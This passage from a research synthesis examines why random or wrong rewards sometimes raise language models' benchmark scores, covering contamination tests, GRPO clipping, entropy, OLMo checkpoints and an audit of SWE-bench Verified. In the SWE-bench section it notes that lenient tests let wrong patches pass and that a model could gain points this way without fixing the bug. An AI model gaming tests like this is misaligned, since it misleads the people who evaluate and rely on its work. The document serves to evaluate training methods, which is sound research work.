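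Partial credit can let a model earn rewards more often. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME 2025 problem, which asks for the number of integer solutions to an equation. The model solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training and 10.2% after training with an all-or-nothing reward. They then used a larger language model to recognise five intermediate steps and rewarded the model for each, giving more credit for later steps. This raised the success rate to 92.2%.

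They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that was almost absent from the starting model. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because they trained and tested on the same problem and designed the reward around its solution. Partial credit also failed for every model that began at 0.00%. They had first trained one of these models to avoid the right answer, 117. With partial credit, it never gave that answer, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. A response earned that amount by completing all five steps or by giving the near miss 118.

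### Code, agents and larger models

Random rewards do not seem to produce similar gains in programming. *Checking the Checkers* reports experiments on code generation in which researchers randomly flipped the verdicts of unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. The models learned nothing when the verdicts carried no information about correctness, and training collapsed when the verdicts were misleading on balance.

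Other experiments in the same synthesis flipped the verdicts for a random share of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions flipped and 75.9% with none flipped. With half flipped, which makes the verdicts uninformative, the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. These experiments used a different training algorithm from GRPO. They also put Qwen2.5-7B's starting score at 4.8%, whereas Shao and colleagues measured 41.6%, so the prompts or the marking must have differed too. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn from very unreliable verdicts as long as they are right more often than wrong, and that gains from uninformative verdicts are unusual.

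There is less evidence about agents that act over many steps. Wang scrambled an additional prediction task but kept the reward for simulated household chores, so the experiment did not test whether the agents needed that reward. The effect of model size is also uncertain. The ten models Shao and colleagues trained have at most 8 billion parameters, and the smaller ones benefited less from wrong rewards. The researchers suspect that larger models retain more from pretraining that such rewards can bring out. If so, the control would be more important for larger models.

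## Checking whether the benchmark was in the training data

When training with a wrong reward raises a language model's score, the first thing to check is whether the model had already seen the benchmark. The simplest check needs no training, and its result affects every other comparison on the same benchmark. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so benchmark questions in Qwen's training data would affect most of this research.

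### Completing a partial question

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each benchmark question and let them continue the text. They counted a question as completed only if the model reproduced the missing words exactly. They also checked whether the continuation contained the right final answer, even though the model had been given only part of the question.

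One MATH-500 question asks for how many integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the part of the question before the words "it true that", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then answered it correctly. Given the same text, Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from coin-toss rewards. The last column gives Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate for comparison.

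| Benchmark | Completed from first 60% | Right answer, whole question | Right answer, first 60% | Right answer, first 40% | Llama completed from first 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 41.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 53.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 14.7% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 0% |
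| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0% |

Mathematical skill can't explain a completion rate of 54.6%, because a half-finished question could continue in many ways. The rate was zero on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, the two benchmarks newer than the model. On AIME 2024, the model answered 4 of the 30 questions correctly whether it saw the whole question or only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it answered 5 correctly when it saw the whole question and none when it saw only the first 60%. This fits the earlier finding that wrong rewards helped this model much more on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one.

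The choice of cut-off affects how often a model can complete a question by guessing. When Wu and colleagues showed the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 and Llama completed 3, although neither model could have seen the questions in training. The last few words of a competition question are often easy to guess. When shown only 60%, neither model completed any, so lucky guesses should be rare at that cut-off.

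A high completion rate shows that the model has seen the question, but not that it has memorised the answer. A model can recall the rest of a question and then work out the answer. Wu and colleagues take the coherent solutions that followed the completed questions as a sign that the training data also contained worked solutions, but a model that is good at mathematics would write coherent solutions without having seen them.

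A low completion rate is harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer model, completed 32.0% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, but Qwen3-8B, the version trained further as an assistant, completed 5.8%. That training presumably taught the model to respond to text rather than continue it, and is unlikely to have erased what the model learned in pretraining. The test therefore works best on base models.

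The prompt also affects the score. All the Qwen figures in the table come from runs without the official chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message. On the full MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% without the template and 50.6% with it. Training on coin-toss rewards had raised the score with the template to 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without it. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. If so, the leak may help explain why the model can score above 70%, while the template explains why it started so much lower.

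### Problems the model cannot have seen

Wu and colleagues also wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, then joins them at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The resulting benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

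45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

A five-step problem combines six such elements, so there are more than a trillion combinations of numbers alone. The researchers generated the problems after Qwen2.5's release, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It can still use anything it has learned about how to do arithmetic.

With answers this precise, a reward for exact matches would almost never pay. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for getting close. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, the reward is

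reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998 and an answer that is 10% too high earns 0.45. The results therefore measure how close the answers were, rather than how many were right.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the remaining 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. With the correct reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With coin-toss rewards, training was unstable. The model made small gains at most on the five-step problems, which they attribute to learning the answer format, and these gains faded on the ten-step problems. With inverted rewards, its performance quickly collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded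 similarly, but even with the correct reward it did not beat the best of 16 attempts by its own starting model.

Wu and colleagues conclude that wrong rewards helped on MATH-500 because of contamination, not mathematical ability. They reason that if ability were the cause, the same rewards should also help on clean problems. But the clean problems they used, RandomCalculation, are long decimal calculations, so they differ from MATH-500 in kind as well as in being new. Coin-toss rewards made this model write Python more often, which is little help with such calculations if the model has to predict the program's output itself. The gain on MATH-500 could therefore have come from writing more Python, which would also explain why it disappeared on RandomCalculation. New questions of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500 would make a better control. Mao and colleagues later found that random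 rewards also helped on synthetic problems, and contamination cannot explain those gains.

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training, measuring their overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both sets of arithmetic problems. They interpret the higher figure as recall of memorised text. However, training on correct rewards produced almost the same gap, with 0.56 on MATH-500 and about 0.2 on the arithmetic, so the gap probably has more to do with the kind of problem than with random rewards.

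### Looking for recall inside the network

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the answers, it is not obvious why it failed to give them before the extra training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that training on wrong rewards activates a shortcut from the question to a stored answer. They compared the original model with a copy that Shao and colleagues had trained on a wrong reward. They classed a question as leaked if the original model got it wrong and the trained copy got it right, and as stable if both got it right.

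This classification assumes part of what it is meant to test. When Shao and colleagues trained with wrong rewards, many of the additional correct answers came from questions on which the model had switched from words to code, and Yan and colleagues may have classed those same questions as leaked. Yan and colleagues also treat Minerva Math as contaminated, partly because wrong rewards raised its score so much, although Wu and colleagues' completion test found an exact match for only 1 of its 272 questions. It would be more informative to check whether the questions that went from wrong to right are the ones the original model can complete from a fragment.

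Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As Qwen was trained on wrong rewards, its perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. One would expect this if Qwen were learning to give memorized answers directly while becoming somewhat worse at modeling language in general.

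Yan and colleagues then looked for the part of the network responsible for the improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B processes text in 28 layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which is thought to store much of the model's factual knowledge. They copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced. Copying the feed-forward parts recovered more than copying the attention parts, and the effect stayed strong up to layer 20 before dropping sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer and that later layers adapt to that signal.

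To test this, they restored the original feed-forward weights in some of the trained model's layers. The table shows accuracy on the questions they classed as leaked.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 restored to original | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 restored to original | 92% | 78% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |
| Original, with trained layers 18–22 | – | 46% |

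Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and hardly affected the stable questions. This is good evidence that those layers contribute to the improvement. But the original model scored 78% on questions that Yan and colleagues had selected because it got them wrong. Many of its original mistakes must therefore have depended on the prompt or on chance, and a model can stop making such mistakes without recalling anything. On Minerva Math, adding the trained layers 18 to 22 to the original model made it slightly worse, so those layers cannot produce the gain alone.

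In another experiment, Yan and colleagues strengthened or weakened ten neurons in a layer while the model was answering. At layer 18, strengthening them raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. However, the team had chosen the neurons partly for promoting the words of the correct answer, so strengthening them could help a model that was working out the answer as well as one that was recalling it. The changes had no consistent effect on the newer benchmark, which is some evidence for recall.

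The last experiment weakened 50 neurons in layer 19, but only on questions that a detector flagged as leaked. The detector flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right, and accuracy on the 128 fell from 100% to 85.2%. It flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the scores there could not change. Because accuracy on the selected questions started at 100%, any disturbance could only lower it. Weakening 50 randomly chosen neurons on the same questions would show how much of the fall was specific to the supposed shortcut.

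One of Yan and colleagues' main examples shows how hard it is to tell recall from reasoning. The task is to rewrite the inequality −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 in the form a < x < b and find a + b. In the successful attempt, the model uses ordinary algebra and gets 4. In the failed attempt, it doesn't add 1 to one of the bounds and gets 3. Yan and colleagues call this an obvious case of leakage, but a capable model could produce both attempts without having seen the question.

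The experiments are therefore fairly strong evidence that particular layers affect these answers, but much weaker evidence that those layers perform recall. The results also vary between models. Qwen3-8B showed some of the same internal patterns, but copying its activity layer by layer did not reveal the peak in the middle layers.

### Random rewards as a check on cleaned data

Developers can also use random rewards to test how well they have cleaned their training data. They remove any text that overlaps with the benchmarks, then train the finished model on random rewards. If its score rises, some benchmark questions may have remained in the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a newer generation of OLMo models, describes this kind of cleaning for the data that teaches a model to prefer better answers. The developers checked every prompt in that data against their evaluation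 benchmarks.

If training with random rewards raises the score, a completion test is still needed, because a change in answer format can also raise it. A flat score is only weak evidence that the benchmark didn't leak, because random rewards often fail to raise the score even when it has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is a likely example. Wrong rewards barely improved its MATH-500 score, yet it answered 31.8% of the questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each one, about twice the rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

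Chance can also hide an effect. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, 16 coin-toss runs from the same OLMo checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run gained 66.5. A developer who tried only one or two runs could easily have seen no gain. Stopping early can also hide a gain, since the smaller Qwen mathematics model improved only after step 100.

The training algorithm can also affect the result. *Olmo 3* describes a modified GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and whose clipping allows larger increases in a token's probability. If clipping caused Qwen's gains from coin-toss rewards, as Shao and colleagues argue, an unchanged score with the modified algorithm might be due to the different clipping rather than clean data. A collapse in the score, like the one Clay and colleagues saw when they trained OLMo 3 on random rewards, is not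 evidence of clean data either, because the damage could hide any memorised answers.

A flat result is only weak evidence that the benchmark has not leaked. Suppose, for illustration, that random rewards raise the score in 30% of runs if the benchmark has leaked and in 10% if it has not. An evaluator who starts with even odds should put the chance of a leak at 75% if the score rises and 44% if it stays flat. Where developers publish the training data, searching it for the benchmark questions is a more direct check.

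### Models that outsiders cannot retrain

Outsiders usually cannot run these training experiments on a closed model because they don't have its weights, but they can still try the completion test through its public interface. A high completion rate would be strong evidence of a leak, but a low rate would be little evidence against one, because the public versions of closed models have almost always had the kind of further training that made Qwen3's completions much rarer.

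The main alternative is to use questions written after the model's training data was collected. *Checking the Checkers* recommends using such questions alongside a contamination test. There need to be enough new questions, and they need to be as hard as the old ones. On a single attempt without the chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 13.3% on AIME 2024 and 16.7% on AIME 2025, which suggests no benefit from having seen the older exam. Averaged over 16 attempts, it scored 18.3% and 6.9%. The averages are more reliable, but with so few questions the difference could still be chance. Once new questions are online, the next model may also train on them. A generator like the one behind RandomCalculation avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of task it can generate.

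Developers have access that outsiders lack, and they sometimes publish their own audits. The best-known recent example is OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems, mostly real bugs from open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes automatic tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

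The audit examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found signs of contamination. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix for at least some problems.

Faulty tests lower the score of a model that finds its own working solution, while contamination raises the score of a model that remembers the original fix. Together they can favour memory over skill, because the remembered fix passes even a test that rejects every other solution. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. If only contaminated models could pass the 82 faulty problems, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. This figure is rough because a faulty test may still accept some independent solutions and OpenAI did not audit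 the other 362 problems. Still, it suggests that further gains in the best scores would have been hard to interpret.

The tests can also be too lenient. In *Checking the Checkers*, an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it tried. A model could gain points by satisfying the tests without fixing the bug, and neither new questions nor a completion test would reveal this.

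OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

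## Checking what the algorithm and the starting model contribute

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with rewards assigned by coin toss, but an irrelevant prompt raised its score by 19.4 points without any training. Part of the gain from training may therefore be recovery from a poor starting score. Only the rest has to come from the training algorithm or from abilities the starting model already had.

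### Measuring the starting score

After training with rewards assigned by coin toss, this model scored slightly below the 72.2% it had reached before training when prompted without the chat template. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment, the successful runs also ended at roughly 70%, so random rewards seem to improve the model's score about as much as a better prompt does. Training with correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, which is 29 points above the usual starting score of 49.4% but only 6 above the untrained score without the template. These comparisons are rough because a trained model might also do better with another prompt. A fairer test would use separate questions to choose the best prompt for each model, then compare the two scores.

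The prompt also has to match the marking program. According to Chen and colleagues, the prompt in the original experiment left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. They included it in their own prompt because their program reads the answer from the box. Without that instruction, a model marked by such a program loses marks for correct answers it doesn't box, and any training that makes boxes more common will raise its score.

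Marking programs also differ from each other in which answers they accept. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The auditors rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

Mao and colleagues found an even larger effect in OLMo models, which sometimes answer a question and then invent another one. The researchers' usual, lenient marking rule can then take a number from the invented question as the answer. Under that rule, training on correct rewards raised an OLMo 3 checkpoint from 15.5% to 93.5%, a gain of 78 points. When they ignored everything after the first answer, the checkpoint scored 53% before training, which reduces the gain to about 40 points. Underestimating the baseline can therefore exaggerate the effect of correct rewards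 too. The 53% score is not definitive either, because the stricter rule may cut off part of a genuine solution.

Oertell and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, argue that random rewards should not make language models reason. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the paper attributes the reported gains to evaluation artefacts and to heuristics in the training algorithm. In the paper's experiments, random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

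However, their training differed from the original. They used a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size and different training questions, and they cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. A lower learning rate changes the model less, so fewer runs would end up far from the starting score in either direction. Their result shows that the gain is fragile, but it can't show that the original gain was an artefact.

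### How clipping works

GRPO may make several updates from the same batch of answers. To keep these updates from going too far, it tracks how much each token's probability has changed since the model wrote the answer:

ratio = current probability / probability when written

For a token in an answer with advantage A, the algorithm tries to increase

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If the answer has a positive advantage, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once the ratio passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, it stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below 0.8. At the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

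Without clipping, coin-toss rewards give an expected gradient of zero, because every possible update has an equally likely opposite. In a group of four answers, for example, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 are as likely as 0, 1, 0, 1, which reverse the sign of every advantage.

A single run can still move the model a long way, because it gets only one sequence of tosses and its updates form a random walk. Mao and colleagues show that even the average behaviour can change, since a step in one direction may alter a score more than the opposite step. The result depends on the model and the prompts, which determine what answers the model writes and which weights the updates change. The optimiser also rescales each gradient using earlier ones, so the steps need not average to zero.

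Clipping removes the symmetry between opposite updates. Once earlier updates have raised a token's ratio above 1.2, clipping blocks any further increase if the token's answer won the coin toss, but the algorithm can still lower the token's probability if the answer lost. On average, this pushes the probability back down. When the ratio is below 0.8, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases, so the probability is pushed back up on average.

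A token that started with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to be 1.08, so it can receive the upward correction but never the downward one. A token that started at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry makes the model favour what it was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes reasoning in code.

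### Whether clipping is strong enough

Chen and colleagues calculated how large the effect of clipping can be. They divided the quantity that GRPO maximises into an unclipped part and the correction made by clipping. With 16 answers per question, 4,096 tokens per answer and ε = 0.2, clipping affected about one token in a thousand. By their bound, the average size of the unclipped part under these settings is at least 17 times that of the correction. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

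The clipping correction could still matter despite its smaller size, because it may keep pushing in the same direction. With coin-toss rewards, the unclipped part is noise that keeps changing direction. The total of n random steps grows with the square root of n, but the total of n steps in one direction grows with n. A steady push one-seventeenth the size of the noise would catch up after about 17² = 289 steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. This calculation shows only that the bound doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, since the real correction may be smaller than the bound allows or may also change direction.

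Training without clipping is a more direct test. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also tried tighter clipping limits, with six runs at ε = 0.15 and six at ε = 0.1. Some runs failed, but the successful ones still reached about 70% accuracy.

OLMo results also show that random rewards can raise a score without clipping. In one set of experiments by Mao and colleagues, no token crossed the clipping limits in 27,500 training steps, yet 5 of the 15 coin-toss runs with four answers per question gained more than 10 points. None of the 15 runs with eight answers per question did, although a larger exploratory search had found almost no difference between the two group sizes. Clipping might still make a gain more likely in some models, but testing that would take many runs because the results vary so much from seed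 to seed.

### Entropy

Clipping affects entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its entropy fell with clipping and rose without it.

They derive a formula for the expected change after one unclipped update:

expected change in entropy ≈ −c × Φ × η²

Here η is the step size, c is a positive constant, and Φ depends on how unevenly the model distributes its probability. If there are only two possible outputs, with probabilities β and 1 − β, then

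Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) × ln(β / (1 − β))

This is positive when β lies between 0.176 and 0.824. A model split 60–40 between two outputs therefore tends to become more certain, while one split 90–10 tends to become less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers estimated a negative Φ on 358 of 500 training questions, which fits the rise in entropy.

Another proposed explanation is that random rewards help by making a model more confident, which lowers its entropy, but this can't be the whole explanation because accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose as well as in some where it fell. When the model was trained on harder questions from past AIME exams, with clipping on, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated without improving. Mao and colleagues link the confidence explanation to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, in which Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues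 (2025) improved models by training them directly to lower their entropy.

Chen and colleagues see clipping mainly as protection against oversized updates. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model taught to imitate the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, on random rewards without clipping. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the gradients exploded and the score dropped sharply.

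### Whether stronger models benefit more

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models are more likely to gain because random rewards do them less harm. Take a group of G answers, of which n are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, correct rewards give the correct answers a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards miss some correct answers and reward some wrong ones. The researchers call the resulting loss of advantage "damage", and its expected value is

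expected damage = n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 if 8 are correct, 3 if 12 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. The variance is a quarter of the expected damage in each case, which would explain why training is smoother for accurate models.

The formula is less helpful for explaining improvement. The expected damage equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards leave correct answers with no average advantage, however strong the model is. The formula also treats correct and wrong answers symmetrically. A model with only one correct answer in 16 has an expected damage of 0.94, less than a model with 12, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed to improve when it was trained on hard questions. The researchers add that for stronger models, a larger share of the damage comes from missing correct answers than from rewarding wrong ones. This could make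 training less harmful, but it still doesn't favour correct answers.

Their experiments do link improvement to model strength. The distilled Llama model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while ordinary Llama models got worse in the original experiment. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. On past AIME questions, the distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B both improved early in training.

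These models differ in more than strength. QwQ-32B is a Qwen model, so its gain is little evidence about other model families. The paper is inconsistent about the distilled Llama, describing it as free of contamination in one passage and reporting in another that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Both models also tend to write long answers, and the experiments limited them to 8,192 tokens. Their scores could have risen because they finished more answers within that limit. Counting unfinished answers before and after training would show whether this happened.

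### What coin tosses cannot teach

Mao and colleagues prove that coin-toss rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Suppose two copies of a model are trained with the same random draws, one alongside a correct answer key and the other alongside a false one. Neither key is used to assign the rewards. Both copies write the same first answer, get the same toss and make the same update, so they also write the same second answer. They stay identical throughout training, so the answer key has no influence on the result.

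The proof does not rule out other sources of information, since the prompt still describes the task and the model can still learn from its own answers. The proof also assumes that nobody uses test scores to decide when to stop or which run to keep. It does not cover the researchers' choice of settings, which drew on an exploratory search of 1,224 runs.

They use this result to define *reachability* as the highest average score that a permitted set of training procedures can achieve from a given model within a fixed budget. If the procedures are not allowed to use correct answers, the average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on the improvement reachable from that model. They propose using this gain to probe "dormant capability", ability that a model has but does not yet use reliably. Because reachability is defined by average scores, the score from the best of many runs cannot be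 used in its place.

### Two checkpoints trained on the same answers

To test whether the starting model matters, Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo 2 checkpoints. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens. The other came 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training, which uses curated data.

Each checkpoint generated a set of answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set, with the same coin-toss rewards and no clipping. They repeated this 16 times. The table shows the scores under their usual marking rule and under a second rule that ignores any new question the model generates.

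| Answers from | Trained checkpoint | Usual rule: start → average end | Usual rule: best run | Second rule: start → average end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5% → 3.1% | 9.5% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pretrained | Mid-trained | 13.5% → 18.0% | 80.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Mid-trained | Pretrained | 2.5% → 5.4% | 14.0% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5% → 27.2% | 57.0% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

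Under the usual rule, the mid-trained checkpoint gained more on average than the other checkpoint from both sets of answers (4.5 points against 0.6, and 13.7 against 2.9). Since both checkpoints learned from the same answers and rewards, the number of wrongly rewarded answers can't explain the difference. This counts against an explanation based only on damage, although Chen and colleagues' theory concerns models that train on their own answers.

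Under the second rule, the pretrained checkpoint is by far the better one before training, but it then gets worse while the other improves. The starting model still matters, although here the apparently weaker one benefits. The second rule also shows that the pretrained checkpoint responded considerably to training, even though its score under the usual rule barely changed.

Some of the improvement may come from a change in how the mid-trained checkpoint presents its answers. Before training, 93.5% of its responses contained a box or the four hash signs that the prompt asks for before the final number, compared with about half after training. Its mid-training data included the GSM8K training questions, whose solutions end with the same hash signs. It may have learned to imitate that ending without working out the right number, and random updates may have made it do so less often. Grading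 the solution steps separately from the final line would test this.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the best scores suggest. Only one of the researchers' six planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In that one, both checkpoints learned from the pretrained checkpoint's answers, and the mid-trained checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction. The evidence that the mid-trained checkpoint responds more strongly is therefore better than the evidence that it improves more often.

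### Training on nonsense questions

Even if the rewards carry no information about the task, the prompts might. Mao and colleagues tested this with the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5%. They varied the training questions but always tested it on real arithmetic problems.

| Practice questions | Runs | Average end score | Best | Gained over 10 points | Fell to 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
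| Arithmetic | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Arithmetic with words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| General knowledge | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the maths instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

Only the general-knowledge questions left the average above the starting score, and practising arithmetic lowered it the most. With random tokens, adding the maths instruction made the results much more variable. Scores changed by more than 10 points in half the runs with the instruction and in none of the runs without it. Four runs with the instruction had large gains, compared with none without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

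Mao and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the model can use task information in the instruction. A simpler explanation is that what the model learned with the instruction in its prompt carried over to the test because the test prompts contained the same instruction. Training altered the added weights by a similar amount in both conditions, which fits this explanation. Wording the instruction differently in training and testing would help separate the two explanations. The random tokens also differed between the conditions, because the version without the instruction excluded digits and words such as "solve".

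Two other models gave mixed results with the instruction and random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B gained more than 10 points in four of eight runs, and its average rose from 44.3% to 50.8%. Llama-3.1-8B gained that much in one run of eight, and its average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

### Three stages across pretraining

Mao and colleagues also trained 37 OLMo 2 checkpoints on their own answers, using correct rewards in four runs and random rewards, set by coin toss, in eight. They describe three stages. An early checkpoint is dormant, and neither kind of reward helps it much. At 34 billion tokens, correct rewards added an average of 0.4 points and random ones 0.5. A later checkpoint is receptive to correct rewards, which added 79.5 points at the end of pretraining, while random ones added 4.3. In mid-training the model becomes autodidactic, or self-taught, and random rewards can also produce large gains.

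The evidence for the first two stages is good, because correct rewards eventually worked in most runs. The third stage is much less stable. The table shows the results of random rewards for all twelve mid-training checkpoints, with average gains calculated from the individual runs.

| Mid-training tokens | Starting score | Average gain | Runs ending at 50% or above, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 13.5% | +26.8 | 4 |
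| 9 billion | 19.0% | +3.6 | 2 |
| 13 billion | 19.0% | −11.8 | 0 |
| 17 billion | 19.5% | −8.3 | 0 |
| 21 billion | 26.0% | +13.3 | 3 |
| 26 billion | 23.5% | −8.8 | 0 |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | +1.0 | 1 |
| 34 billion | 14.5% | +9.4 | 0 |
| 38 billion | 21.0% | +1.5 | 1 |
| 42 billion | 11.5% | +20.4 | 3 |
| 47 billion | 18.5% | +3.4 | 1 |
| 50 billion | 20.5% | −6.7 | 0 |

The average gain across all twelve is 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining, where the researchers call the effect weak. Even at the best checkpoint, the whole gain comes from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. The other four averaged about 10%, below where they started.

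Mid-training seems to make occasional large jumps possible. Of 96 random-reward runs in mid-training, 15 ended at 50% or above under the lenient marking rule, compared with none of 200 in pretraining. But under the strict rule, all 15 scored below 50%, and 14 scored below 5%. The jumps mean that more correct numbers were found under the lenient rule, which may reflect better arithmetic, a different way of writing answers, or both.

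The comparison between correct and random rewards is not perfectly controlled either. Unlike the correct-reward runs, the random-reward runs included an extra term that slightly lowered the probability of whatever the model had just written. This term isn't necessary for a gain, because the experiment with shared answers produced one without it, but it could have affected how often the jumps occurred.

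Other OLMo experiments partly support the three stages. In OLMo 3, random rewards lowered the average early in mid-training, but late in mid-training they raised it from 30% to 47.7%. The order of the stages also looked similar when the researchers trained OLMo 2 on worked solutions with the numbers hidden, a method that uses neither clipping nor comparisons within a group. That comparison is only qualitative, because the researchers no longer had the individual runs and had to read the results off an earlier chart.

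### Experiments that could separate the explanations

*Checking the Checkers* notes that the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. More than one explanation may be correct, even for the same model, so a useful experiment would change one factor at a time and report the results for every seed.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
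| Poor baseline or marking | The gain shrinks when the starting model gets a suitable prompt and fair marking | Save all answers before and after training, then compare both models under the same prompts and marking rules |
| Contamination | The gain appears only on questions the model has seen | Test on new questions of the same type and difficulty |
| Clipping | The gain disappears or becomes rarer without clipping | Train many seeds with and without clipping, with updates small enough to keep both stable |
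| Less damage in stronger models | The gain depends on how many practice answers are correct | Train one model on easy and hard questions from the same subject |
| Dormant capability | Some models improve more than others from identical answers and rewards, under any reasonable marking rule | Repeat the shared-answer experiment with checkpoints that start level under several marking rules |
| Random drift and selection of the best run | The average gain is near zero, and the best score rises with the number of runs | Fix the number of runs in advance, report the average, and compare it with random weight changes of the same size |

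## Replacing the labels in demonstrations, preferences and prompts

Developers can also express an objective through solved examples in a prompt, worked solutions for a model to imitate, or people's choices between two answers. Experimenters can replace the labels in each of these much as they replace rewards. The last two tests in the table look similar but examine a benchmark or a measuring tool rather than a training objective.

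| What the experimenter changes | What stays | What a high score then shows |
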